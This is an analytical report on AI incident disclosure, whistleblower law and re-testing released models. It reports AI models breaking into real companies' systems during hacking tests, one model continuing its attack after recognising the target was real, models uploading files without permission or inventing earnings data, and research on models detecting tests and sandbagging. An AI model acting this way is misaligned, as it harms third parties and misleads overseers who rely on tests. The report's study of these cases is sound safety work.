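| Google | From Irregular, late July | Press report, then company confirmation, September 18 | About 7 weeks |

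The dates for OpenAI come from its own account (OpenAI, 2026). The date of Meta's disclosure is uncertain. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) dates it to August 5, but Fortune (2026) reports that the news site The Information broke the story on August 6 and that Meta then confirmed it.

Anthropic's post probably made it harder for the others to stay silent. It named Irregular, so any reporter could ask which other developers had used the same tests. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* describes an outlet asking this in August, after three developers had come forward. Irregular replied that it was still investigating and could not "go into further details". News outlets did not report Google's part in the problem for another six weeks.

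Google thought the breaches did not require public disclosure, The Irish Times reported in *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google's explanation was that the model had not damaged the companies it broke into, according to *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea* by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which cites The Guardian. Google also said that it had notified the authorities, that the three companies knew, and that Gemini had stopped in every case. The breaches Anthropic disclosed were worse in some respects. One of its models extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data, and another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

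An organisation can reasonably treat an incident as less urgent if it caused no damage, but that is a poor reason to keep it from everyone who relies on the tests. Gemini had guessed a password to a real company's service. That mattered to anyone judging how Google tests its models or how Gemini behaves when an exercise goes wrong, whether or not the company lost anything.

Late disclosure also distorted the public's view of the other three developers, possibly to their disadvantage. Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that four companies separately losing control of their models would be evidence about the models, whereas one badly configured test environment is mostly evidence about a supplier. If all four had disclosed together, readers could have seen sooner how far the shared supplier explained the breaches.

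Four cases can't establish that Anthropic and OpenAI are more honest. OpenAI had just disclosed the Hugging Face attack and was under intense scrutiny, so it could hardly expect another breach to stay secret. OpenAI's incident was more serious than Anthropic's, so Anthropic had less to fear from a comparison, and its post explained at length how the two differed. Google may have thought its breaches were too minor for anyone to pursue.

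The laws would not have required any of the companies to publish. As the companies described them, the breaches don't fit California's definition of a critical safety incident, because they caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, and the models did not try to deceive their developers. New York's law was not yet in force. The EU Code might have required a signatory to report a serious enough breach to the AI Office within five days, and perhaps to update its model report, but not to tell the public.

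### OpenAI's voluntary deadlines

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI introduced its own timetable for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can flag a suspected case, and that safety and alignment teams then decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it needs no investigation and within twelve if it needs a minor one. Complex cases take longer and have no fixed deadline.

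OpenAI applied its new approach to six earlier incidents, the oldest from the previous October. In two of them, models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. In another, a model searched public code for leaked passwords to online services, then invented earnings data when it could not get the real figures. The timetable of six business days would be a large improvement on an eleven-month delay if the company kept to it.

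OpenAI can still decide which timetable applies. The slowest track generally covers complex cases involving third parties, including those that outsiders most need to hear about because other people's systems or data are at stake. OpenAI gave its account of the Irregular breach four business days after Irregular told it, so it can move quickly in such cases when it wants to. It also says it may publish a first notice before an investigation ends. A fixed deadline for that notice would solve much of this problem.

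A deadline for publishing also doesn't guarantee that an affected organisation hears about an incident promptly. OpenAI delayed telling Australia about an incident involving the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A system's operator may need to change passwords or check records long before anyone is ready to publish an explanation, so a good rule would set a separate, much shorter deadline for warning the operator.

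Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no shared disclosure standards. This fairly describes the situation in September 2026. But a company can abandon a voluntary deadline when keeping it becomes expensive, without risking a fine.

### The costs of disclosure

Organisations that have to explain an error in public tend to choose their words defensively. Irregular told The Record that there were "no current open issues" but would not say whether it meant faults in its test environment or breaches it had not yet disclosed. Later in August it published the post *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which it said it had timed to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google had not yet commented publicly, so a reader could easily have concluded that the three known developers were the only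 ones involved.

Irregular also wrote that the incidents had occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. This figure helps readers judge how hard the problem was to detect, but Irregular did not say how many simulations it had run, so they could not work out the number of breaches. The Record noted that the post gave no total and added nothing to what the developers had already disclosed.

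Anthropic also chose its words carefully, describing its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. But it also reported a fact that a critic could use to dispute that description: in all four runs involving one older model, the model recognised that its target was real and kept attacking. Rules that require specific facts, such as dates, the number of runs and the systems affected, are therefore likely to help outsiders more than rules that require an explanation.

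A second drawback is that people may write less down. If a document can trigger a duty to report, an engineer may prefer to raise a doubt in conversation, and a manager may prefer not to commission the analysis that would settle it. How easily a company can avoid the duty this way depends on the rule's wording. California's deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents may never face a deadline. The CPSC's rule is harder to avoid because it holds companies responsible for what they should have known. But even that rule depends on somebody later finding enough evidence to show what a careful company would have learned.

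Reporting also takes time from people who could be doing safety work. During the drafting of the EU Code, one industry submission argued that six-monthly reports would divert engineers into producing redundant documents, and that developers should update a report only when a model's risks changed substantially. This would save effort when nothing has changed, but it would rely on the developer to notice when something has. With a fixed date, the developer has to check even when it doesn't suspect a problem.

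A detailed disclosure can help attackers. An account of how a model broke into a company may reveal a weakness the company has not fixed, and others may use a full record of the attack to repeat it. Anthropic withheld most of its records for this reason and promised to release only one, lightly redacted, while it worked on making the others available. OpenAI's timetable also allows it to delay details for security reasons.

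Security can justify delaying the technical details of an incident, but it seldom justifies hiding that the incident occurred. Google could have announced in early August that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test, without naming the companies or explaining how it got in. Outsiders would then have known enough to ask whether Google's safety findings still held, and attackers would have learned almost nothing.

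## Internal dissent and whistleblower protection

Employees often know more about the weaknesses of a safety finding than outsiders do, including which results the team discounted and who objected. Disclosure duties also depend on employees, since an organisation can't report a problem until somebody inside notices it and speaks up. A *protected disclosure* is a report of wrongdoing or danger for which the law forbids retaliation. Whistleblower laws can make errors more likely to become public, but only if the laws cover the kinds of doubt employees have about safety findings.

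### From supervisor to newspaper

An employee who doubts a safety finding usually tells a supervisor first. If nothing happens, she may file a formal objection or write to senior executives, then go to a regulator, and finally to legislators or the press. Her concern can go unresolved at any of these steps. Her supervisor may persuade her to soften it, or executives may give her objection to the team whose work she criticised. The regulator may have no power over the problem, and a journalist may not be able to check a technical claim. She may also give up because she signed a confidentiality agreement or needs a good reference.

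The chance that an error is exposed therefore depends on how many people know about it and how willing each is to speak. Suppose 20 employees know, and each independently has a 3 percent chance of reporting it outside the organisation. The chance that at least one does is about 46 percent (1 − 0.97²⁰). The agency in the earlier example, which cared only about its reputation, did better to stay silent when the chance of exposure was below about 57 percent, so it would keep quiet here. If legal protection raises each employee's chance of reporting to 5 percent, the chance of exposure rises to 64 percent, and the agency does better to admit the error.

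The agency could respond by telling fewer people. If only five employees know, the chance of exposure is 23 percent even with the protection. Employees also influence one another. If each waits for a colleague to go first, all may stay silent, but one person who speaks and keeps her job may encourage the rest.

### David Graham and Vioxx

David Graham was an associate director in the FDA's safety office, which could advise on approved drugs but could not act against them. In November 2000, Merck published a trial in which patients on high-dose Vioxx had about five times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck said this was because naproxen protected the heart. Graham doubted this and also worried about the lower dose, which most patients took but the trial had not tested.

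He spent almost three years studying the question with Kaiser Permanente, a Californian healthcare organisation. On August 11, 2004, he showed his supervisors a draft conference poster concluding that doctors should not prescribe the high dose.

Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, told the Senate Finance Committee that managers had pressured him to change his conclusions. He said the head of the approval office had suggested a change because the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against the high dose. That would be a poor reason, since the agency's plans are not evidence about whether a drug is dangerous.

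Sandra Kweder, the approval office's deputy director, described the same events as scientific review in *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D* (2004). She said that colleagues had questioned the study's design and statistics and had pointed out that the label already discouraged long-term use of the high dose. She said Graham then "chose to revise his conclusions voluntarily". Graham agreed that he had made the revision himself, but told the senators he did so because he thought managers would otherwise stop him from presenting the data (Senate Finance Committee, *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx*, 2005).

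Graham presented the poster in France with a disclaimer. He testified that a senior manager in his office called the study "a scientific rumor" at a meeting on September 22. Merck withdrew Vioxx eight days later because of its own trial, which Graham had not known about. Without that trial, his dissent might have changed very little, because the officials with the power to act had already seen his results and thought no further action was needed.

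Graham also described less visible ways of stopping a concern. He said managers tried to make safety staff remove recommendations from their reports because the approval office would have to act on any that remained or explain why it hadn't. The rules on publishing were also unclear. By his account, one policy gave managers two weeks to clear an article and another let him publish with a disclaimer. When he asked whether anything prevented him from submitting his article, he was only asked to hold off.

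#### What happened to Graham

Before he testified, Graham asked the Government Accountability Project, a non-profit group that helps whistleblowers, for advice. Its legal director, Tom Devine, said that FDA managers then telephoned anonymously and accused Graham of bullying and possible scientific misconduct. California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job* reports that Devine asked the managers for documents and they could not support the accusations. *Crisis deepens at the US Food and Drug Administration* (Lenzer, 2004) reports that the FDA later admitted a senior manager had contacted the group, but said it had not known beforehand. Graham told Multinational Monitor that the director of his centre had also accused him of misconduct to the editor of the *Lancet*, the medical journal considering his study.

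Graham expected the FDA to move him to another job. KFF Health News' *FDA Responds to JAMA Studies on Cholesterol Drug Baycol, Reviews Records* reports that the agency said it did not condone retaliation. The FDA later let him publish, and he was still working there in 2010. His visibility probably helped him, since any punishment would have drawn attention from senators and reporters, a protection that a less prominent employee would not have had.

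#### Was he right?

The *Lancet* published the study in 2005 as *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*. Compared with patients on Celebrex, a similar painkiller, those on high-dose Vioxx had 3.58 times the odds of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death (95 percent confidence interval 1.27 to 10.11). Graham had given the Senate a figure of 3.7. At the standard dose, the odds ratio was 1.47 (0.99 to 2.17), close to the 1.5 in his testimony.

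The reviewers' caution had some basis. According to the Pink Sheet's *FDA/Kaiser Study Revises Cardiovascular Risk For Merck's Vioxx*, the researchers had to revise some of their data because they had misapplied their own criteria for including patients. The correction hardly changed the comparison with Celebrex, but no one could have known that before the data were checked.

Graham testified that the FDA treated a drug as safe until someone was 95 percent sure it was not. The result for the standard dose shows why he objected to that rule. The evidence of harm narrowly missed conventional statistical significance (p = 0.054), although he estimated that this dose accounted for at least 80 percent of the drug's use. A regulator following the rule would treat the danger as unproven, but the public-interest test from the first section would probably favour looking again.

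Graham's estimate of the harm was much less certain. His own study implied nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He also calculated a range of 88,000 to 139,000 using the risks in Merck's trials, and those figures made headlines. The head of the FDA's drug centre called his estimates "junk science", according to KFF Health News' *FDA Allows Research on Painkiller Vioxx by Graham To Be Published*. But even the lowest estimate would have been a very serious problem.

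Graham also named five other drugs he thought the FDA should look at again. Manufacturers withdrew two of them over heart risks, Bextra in 2005 and the weight-loss drug Meridia in 2010. The cholesterol drug Crestor and the asthma drug Serevent stayed on sale. Generic versions of the acne drug Accutane did too, but under much tighter controls. A well-informed insider can therefore be worth hearing even when wrong about some drugs.

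### Differing professional opinions at the NRC

Graham told the Senate that he didn't know whom to approach inside the FDA except an ombudsman, and he thought nobody expected the ombudsman to help. The FDA had only just announced its procedure for dissenting staff. The NRC already had formal procedures. Its staff can file a non-concurrence while colleagues are still working on a decision, or a differing professional opinion (DPO) once the agency has taken a position. An employee can therefore use a DPO to request that the agency reopen a safety finding.

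Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's directive on differing professional opinions (NRC, 2023), a panel of knowledgeable employees reviews each opinion. The employee who filed it has some say in who sits on the panel. The panel makes recommendations, but an office or regional director, or their deputy, makes the decision. The employee can appeal to the agency's chief operating executive or, for some offices, to the Commission itself. The directive forbids reprisals and leaves staff free to take safety concerns to the inspector general or Congress.

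The director who decides on an employee's objection may also run the office whose work is in dispute. In 2008 an employee objected to how staff were closing a long-running safety issue, the risk that debris from a broken pipe could block a reactor's emergency cooling. Leeds headed the reactor regulation office, which was handling the issue, and he appointed the three members of the review panel (Leeds, *Ad Hoc Review Panel*, 2008). Even if the panel is impartial, a director in this position is partly reviewing their own work.

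The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) doesn't have to publish every record of a differing professional opinion (DPO). Officials check whether they can release the records, and the agency's weekly report summarises only public cases. When the NRC releases the records, outsiders can read the objection, the panel's reasoning and the director's decision together, which is more than most other organisations disclose about an internal disagreement.

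#### Retaliation at the NRC

In 2013 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's enforcement office surveyed staff who had filed formal objections. About three-quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63 percent felt colleagues had excluded them from work, and 25 percent thought they had missed promotions. Only 32 percent said managers had fully considered their views before deciding. According to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), the inspector general substantiated several claims of poor reviews.

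These figures probably describe a small group, because few people file objections. Those with bad experiences may also have been more likely to reply, and a poor review can follow an objection without being a punishment for it. A later study, which the NRC released in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), gives the example of an employee who wrongly blames a cancelled training course on having spoken up. The study found no conclusive evidence of widespread reprisal, but it found that fear of reprisal may keep staff quiet. It argued that perception matters as much as reality, because an employee who expects punishment will stay silent whether or not it would have come.

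The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, interprets the same evidence more harshly. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, it cites a 2015 survey of NRC employees in which only 68 percent said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. The rest did not necessarily fear retaliation, since some may have had no opinion. But 20 percent said they had heard of someone receiving a negative reaction in the past year after raising a differing view. The group also reports in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* that only 15 percent of staff would be willing to use the DPO programme for a safety concern, though some of the rest may prefer an informal conversation.

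None of these surveys measures how often dissenting staff were right or how often a DPO changed a finding. To find out, researchers would need to follow the objections for years and see which problems occurred.

#### Faster decisions from 2026

In March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shortened both of its procedures for handling staff disagreement. It now aims to decide a differing professional opinion (DPO) within 11 to 21 business days, down from a target of 135 that it did not always meet. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the agency receives about ten cases a year or fewer across both procedures. Staff will now score each case for safety significance, check that the NRC has not already dealt with the issue, and work on nothing else until they finish.

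A fast review helps a dissenting employee because the disputed finding usually stays in force while she waits. But her disagreement with managers may be about how much the issue matters for safety. If the person scoring the case shares the managers' view, a serious concern could get the quickest and least thorough review. The rule against repeat reviews may also protect an earlier review that was wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's two trials averaged 7.5 business days, but both were non-concurrences, so they don't show how well a differing professional opinion (DPO) panel can re-examine an established finding in a month.

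### Evidence from corporate fraud

Most measurements of whistleblowing come from fraud cases. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined reported frauds at large US companies from 1996 to 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator of US financial markets. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person lost their job, quit under pressure or ended up with significantly different duties. The study includes only discovered frauds, so it can't show how many employees knew of a fraud and said nothing.

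Financial rewards seem to encourage reporting. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money it recovers. Such rewards are common in healthcare because the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare and 14 percent elsewhere. The industries differ in other ways, but Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found a compatible result in a 2021 study of lawsuits under the Act. Larger incentives were associated with more lawsuits, and with a larger share that the government joined or that ended in a settlement. If rewards had mainly attracted weak claims, those shares should have fallen.

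Internal reports may help the company that receives them. Stubben and Welch (2020) studied records from a large provider of whistleblowing hotlines. Companies whose employees used the hotlines more went on to have fewer and smaller lawsuits and government fines. The hotlines may not be the cause, since well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer rules. Still, the result suggests that a large number of internal complaints is not necessarily a sign of a bad company.

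Legal protection after retaliation has a weaker record. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of public companies who report certain kinds of fraud. Moberly (2007) found that in the law's first three years, only 3.6 percent of complainants won at the initial investigation and 6.5 percent of those who appealed won before an administrative judge. Some complaints were surely weak, but an employee with a 6.5 percent chance of recovering $500,000 in lost pay can expect only $32,500 on average, before legal fees, so the law may do little to reassure employees.

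This evidence applies less well to disputed safety judgements than to fraud. Fraud usually leaves documentary proof, and the money recovered can fund a reward. An engineer who thinks a safety finding is wrong often has only a different reading of the same tests, and there may be no fine to share. Paying her whenever the organisation changed a finding could encourage exaggerated warnings, but a reward paid only after a disaster would come too late. The evidence on internal reporting and retaliation probably transfers better, because a manager can punish a safety engineer in the same ways they can punish an accountant.

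### When a doubtful finding breaks no law

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left his job as a researcher at OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. He risked losing almost $2 million in equity, but OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The letter asked AI companies to drop such agreements, set up anonymous channels to their boards and to regulators, and tolerate public warnings if those channels failed. It argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they protect reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

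Suppose an engineer discovers the broken test tool from the previous section, which undermined a developer's safety finding. She tells her manager, who does nothing. Nobody has been hurt, and it is unclear whether anyone has broken a law. Her protection depends on where she works and how she describes the problem.

| Law or proposal | Status in November 2026 | What an employee may report | Does it cover the engineer? |
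|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | Only if assessing or managing such risks is part of her job |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending in Congress | A substantial and specific danger, a failure to respond to one, a breach of federal law, or a security weakness | Probably, if she can describe a specific danger |
| EU whistleblower directive | Applies to the AI Act since August 2026 | A breach of the AI Act | Probably, if the Act required a valid test |
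| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | In force, with changes under consultation | Several kinds of wrongdoing, including danger to anyone's health or safety | Perhaps, if she reasonably believes somebody is in danger |

#### California and Congress

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or authority to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. An engineer who only maintains test software might not be covered, although she may be the first to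 know that a test was invalid.

The danger the engineer reports must also meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) consider this threshold too high. But SB 53 also protects reports that a developer has broken the law's rules, including its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the developer repeats its finding after she has told it about the broken tool, she may be able to report that statement as a violation.

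Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further by protecting reports of a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody had broken the law. According to the Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would also cover a company's failure to respond appropriately to such a danger, which comes close to protecting a request to reopen a safety finding. Employees would have six years to bring a claim, but the bill offers no rewards. Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley tried to speed the original bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November.

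The word "specific" could still leave the engineer unprotected. The same standard already applies to US federal employees, and in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be. The engineer may be unable to show any of these things, because she knows only that the developer has no good evidence that the model is safe. Legislators could close this gap by also protecting reports that a published safety finding lacks the support its developer claims for it.

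#### Europe and Britain

The EU directive covers breaches of EU law, including acts that defeat a law's purpose. Since the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate and reduce serious risks, an invalid evaluation could count as a breach. The employee may go straight to the authorities and needs only reasonable grounds to believe her information is true. She can usually go public if the authorities take no appropriate action within the directive's time limit, or sooner if the public faces imminent danger.

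British whistleblowing law covers reports of danger to health or safety, even if no law has been broken. But the government is asking whether the law's list of wrongdoing captures AI risks to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure, according to Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026). The consultation, which closes on January 8, 2027, also considers requiring employers with at least 50 staff to have proper whistleblowing procedures, and giving dismissed employees 14 days instead of seven to seek temporary reinstatement or continued pay. Another proposal would reward people who report economic crime, but not those who report safety problems.

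One question in the consultation, especially relevant to disputed findings, concerns the test for reporting to a regulator. A worker must reasonably believe that the information is "substantially true", a requirement that doesn't apply when she reports to her employer. This need not be hard for the engineer to meet if she reports that the tool was broken and leaves the regulator to decide what that means, but it is much harder if she feels she must first prove that the model is dangerous.

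### The warnings at OpenAI

In September 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives months before the attack on Hugging Face to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the version DT Next reprinted, executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

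OpenAI's spokesman said that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said it recognised "a need to move faster", had slowed some development, and was strengthening security in research and testing. The Times, which disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, had seen messages between the employees and the executives. Its account is therefore stronger than one based on memory alone, but readers cannot see the full exchange or how many other warnings the executives had received. If they received 200 that year and three came true, ignoring these two would look less reckless. It would still be hard to defend, because better monitoring during tests is a small burden compared with the harm of an attack on another company, and it would have been worthwhile even if neither employee was certain.

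OpenAI had internal channels, but the warnings seem to have stopped with the people responsible for the release schedule and not reached anyone with both the power and the motive to delay a test. Similarly, an outside security researcher told the Times that his report of a serious flaw languished in OpenAI's official programme until he contacted friends at the company and its security chief. An employee with fewer friends among the senior staff might not have pursued a concern beyond the official channel.

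The two employees were not authorised to speak to the press. SB 53 would not clearly have protected them for doing so, since newspapers are not among the recipients it names.

### Mistaken reports and confidentiality

Some whistleblowers are wrong, and a few are malicious. Investigations take time from other safety work, and an accusation can harm a colleague who did nothing improper. But a law that protected only correct reports would discourage many useful ones. An engineer who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a finding is wrong may have good reason to ask for a review, yet under such a law she would have a 90 percent chance of losing her protection. Most newer laws and proposals therefore protect people who had reasonable grounds when they spoke, though an employer can still discipline somebody who knowingly lies.

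Companies also have good reasons for confidentiality, including the security risks of detailed disclosures and the value of their code to rivals. The Right to Warn letter accepted that employees should protect trade secrets and try an adequate anonymous channel before going public. That is reasonable if the recipient can read and understand the evidence and doesn't report to the people who made the finding. Where no such channel exists, a confidentiality agreement that also bars disclosure to regulators can keep an error secret for as long as the employees who know about it comply.

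## What it takes to re-test a released AI model

A safety finding about an AI model is, in principle, much easier to check than one about a drug or a crash. The FDA could not give Arava to the same patients again and see whether their livers failed, and the NTSB had to judge the crash of N525EG from marks on broken parts. An AI model consists mostly of its *weights*, the numbers its developer sets during training, and a copy works just like the original. A developer that kept the weights, the test and the settings can repeat the test years later, or run a harder one on the same model.

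Repeating a test means recreating its conditions, not reproducing each run exactly. A model's output is usually partly random, so two runs of the same task can differ, and reviewers have to compare success rates over many runs.

A developer can also restart a model partway through an old run and change one thing, which an accident board can't do with a pilot. Anthropic did this in 2026 with the record of Claude Mythos 5 attacking real systems during a hacking test. Its researchers restarted the model near points where it had done something harmful, and inserted a reminder to leave alone any system that its task had not named. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder came right before its next action, but in only 40 percent when it had taken three turns since the reminder.

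Good records also make a review cheaper. In the first section's example, a review costs $2 million and is justified if the chance of error is at least 0.4 percent. If the developer kept everything and can repeat the test for $100,000, a 0.02 percent chance is enough.

### What a developer has to keep

| What to keep | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Weights of the version tested | Repeating the test, or running a stronger one |
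| A variant that rarely refuses requests | Measuring abilities that the released version would decline to show |
| Test tasks, code and scoring method | Telling a faulty test from a dangerous model |
| Prompts, tools, settings and number of attempts | Recreating the original conditions |
| The full record of every run | Scoring old answers again, and looking for problems nobody looked for at the time |
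| Filters and monitors used at release | Checking what users could actually get from the model |
| Training data and intermediate versions | Tracing a problem to its cause |

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised to keep the weights of every model it releases, and of later models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI developers. The promise does not clearly cover the intermediate versions that developers test before a release. These can matter too, since an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was responsible for one of Anthropic's break-ins.

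Storing an unused model's weights costs far less than keeping the model available to the public. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the cost of serving models rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. On January 5, 2026, Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3, the first model to go through its full retirement process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists limits on research among the downsides of retiring models. Once a developer retires a model, outsiders can run it only with the developer's permission, so the developer may become the only one able to check a finding that anyone could once have checked.

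A silent update causes a similar problem while the model is still on sale. If a developer changes the weights, hidden instructions or safety filters but keeps the model's name, an outsider who repeats an old test may get a different result and be unable to tell whether the first finding was wrong or the product has changed. Dated version names largely solve this if the developer keeps the old versions running.

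Some weights may be too dangerous to keep. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom imagines a model so dangerous that its developer has to shut it down at once. Keeping its weights could then be unacceptably reckless, because somebody might steal them or an AI system might copy them out. The developer could destroy the weights and keep the test records, which would let reviewers look for mistakes in the old tests but not run better ones.

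Developers also have reason to worry about records, which can expose their mistakes. A company that deletes old runs to save space or protect privacy makes its errors harder to find, whether or not it means to. Anthropic generally stores the records of its benchmark tests, and without them it could not have searched 141,006 old runs for break-ins in July 2026.

### Better methods and faulty tests

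*Elicitation* is the prompting, tools and computing power that testers use to bring out what a model can do. It improves after a model's release, so a model that failed a task in March may succeed in September with the same weights. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's abilities.

A re-test with better elicitation can show that the developer underestimated the model from the start. If the re-test also fails to elicit a capability, that is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the new methods failed too. OpenAI has promised to watch for new techniques and reassess its tests as needed. This helps with the next model, but does not clearly commit the company to re-testing older models that it tested with weaker methods.

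Faulty test tasks can hide an ability too. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks, and the developer would have added protections at 45 percent. An engineer then discovers that 20 of the tasks reject every correct answer. The model solved 40 of the 80 sound tasks, or 50 percent, which is above the threshold. If the developer kept records of the runs, it can correct the score in an afternoon without using the model. But if a broken tool denied the model a fair chance to succeed, as in the earlier example, the developer would have to fix the tool and run the test again.

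If a test's questions and answers were in the training data, the model may have memorised them. This makes it look more capable than it is in a test of dangerous knowledge, and safer than it is in a test of whether it refuses harmful requests. The developer can write new tasks of the same kind and compare the scores. A much lower score on the new tasks suggests memorisation, although they may just be harder. Giving both sets to a model that could not have seen either would help the developer tell which explanation is right.

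The scoring may also have changed. Developers often use an AI model to grade other models' answers, and Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in the absolute rates from a single grader. A reviewer who uses a new grader should therefore also regrade the old runs with it. Otherwise, the model could seem to have got worse only because the new grader is stricter.

### Models that recognise a test

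Repeating a test exactly is of little use if the model recognised it as a test, because the model may do so again and behave in the same unrepresentative way.

In 2025, models were already fairly good at telling tests from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of records from both. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. OpenAI's framework of the same year listed *sandbagging* as a subject for research. A model is sandbagging when it performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use. If OpenAI cannot overcome this in a test, it plans to assume a conservative upper estimate of the model's ability.

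A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, which makes the finding too favourable, or worse, because it thinks that nothing it damages is real. Anthropic ran into the second problem when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved similarly in about 30 percent. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about what the result implied for real systems.

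A model's statement that it is in a simulation does not prove that it acted for that reason. Researchers replayed the old Mythos 5 record from one point, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, yet it still took the forbidden step about 45 percent of the time. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live public system made it abandon its original route. Mythos 5 could also recognise the evidence. Separate copies of the model, shown each piece by itself, judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly said so after only about 1 percent of its actions.

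A useful re-test varies how real the same situation looks to the model and checks whether the model's actions change. If harmful actions become rarer as the situation looks more real, the original test probably overstated the danger. If they become more common, the test probably understated it. If nothing changes, the model's recognition that it was being tested is less likely to explain the original result, although the model may not have believed the new evidence about whether the situation was real.

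### New uses and errors in training

A safety finding can be correct when a model is released and stop being true later, for example if the developer gives the model a web browser, lets customers train it further, or publishes its weights. Re-testing the model with its new tools would show what it can do with them. A bad result would mean that the finding was out of date, not that the original testers had made a mistake, so the developer should find it easier to admit.

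New users are a harder case because the model may be unchanged, but some safety findings depend on who has access. For example, a developer may judge a capable hacking model safe because only a few vetted security firms can use it. If the developer later sells it to everyone, re-testing its hacking ability would add little. Reviewers would need to test the filters and monitoring that now have to replace the vetting.

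A developer may also discover after release that something went wrong in training, such as rewarding the wrong behaviour. Re-testing the model can show whether it behaves badly, but not whether the error is the cause. To find that out, the developer would have to train a comparison model without the error, which can be very expensive, or study versions saved during training to see when the behaviour appeared.

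Even a thorough search can fail to find a cause. Anthropic searched its production models and training data as far back as the Claude 4 series for the source of Mythos 5's tendency to explain away evidence. It found examples in training runs, but they did not become more common as training went on, and it could not identify a single root cause. A developer that does find a cause should also re-examine every other model that went through the same training.

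### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a developer runs a test 300 times and the model never fails. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, 300 independent runs would still produce no failures about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The developer can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If customers gave the model a million similar tasks, a 1 percent rate would mean 10,000 failures.

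After *n* runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, so the developer would need about 3,000 clean runs to lower it to 0.1 percent. Keeping old models also helps here, because the developer can combine new runs with earlier ones. If the same model completes another 300 clean runs after its first 300, the limit falls from about 1 percent to about 0.5 percent. If the developer has updated the model in the meantime, the two sets of runs describe different models and it can't simply add them together.

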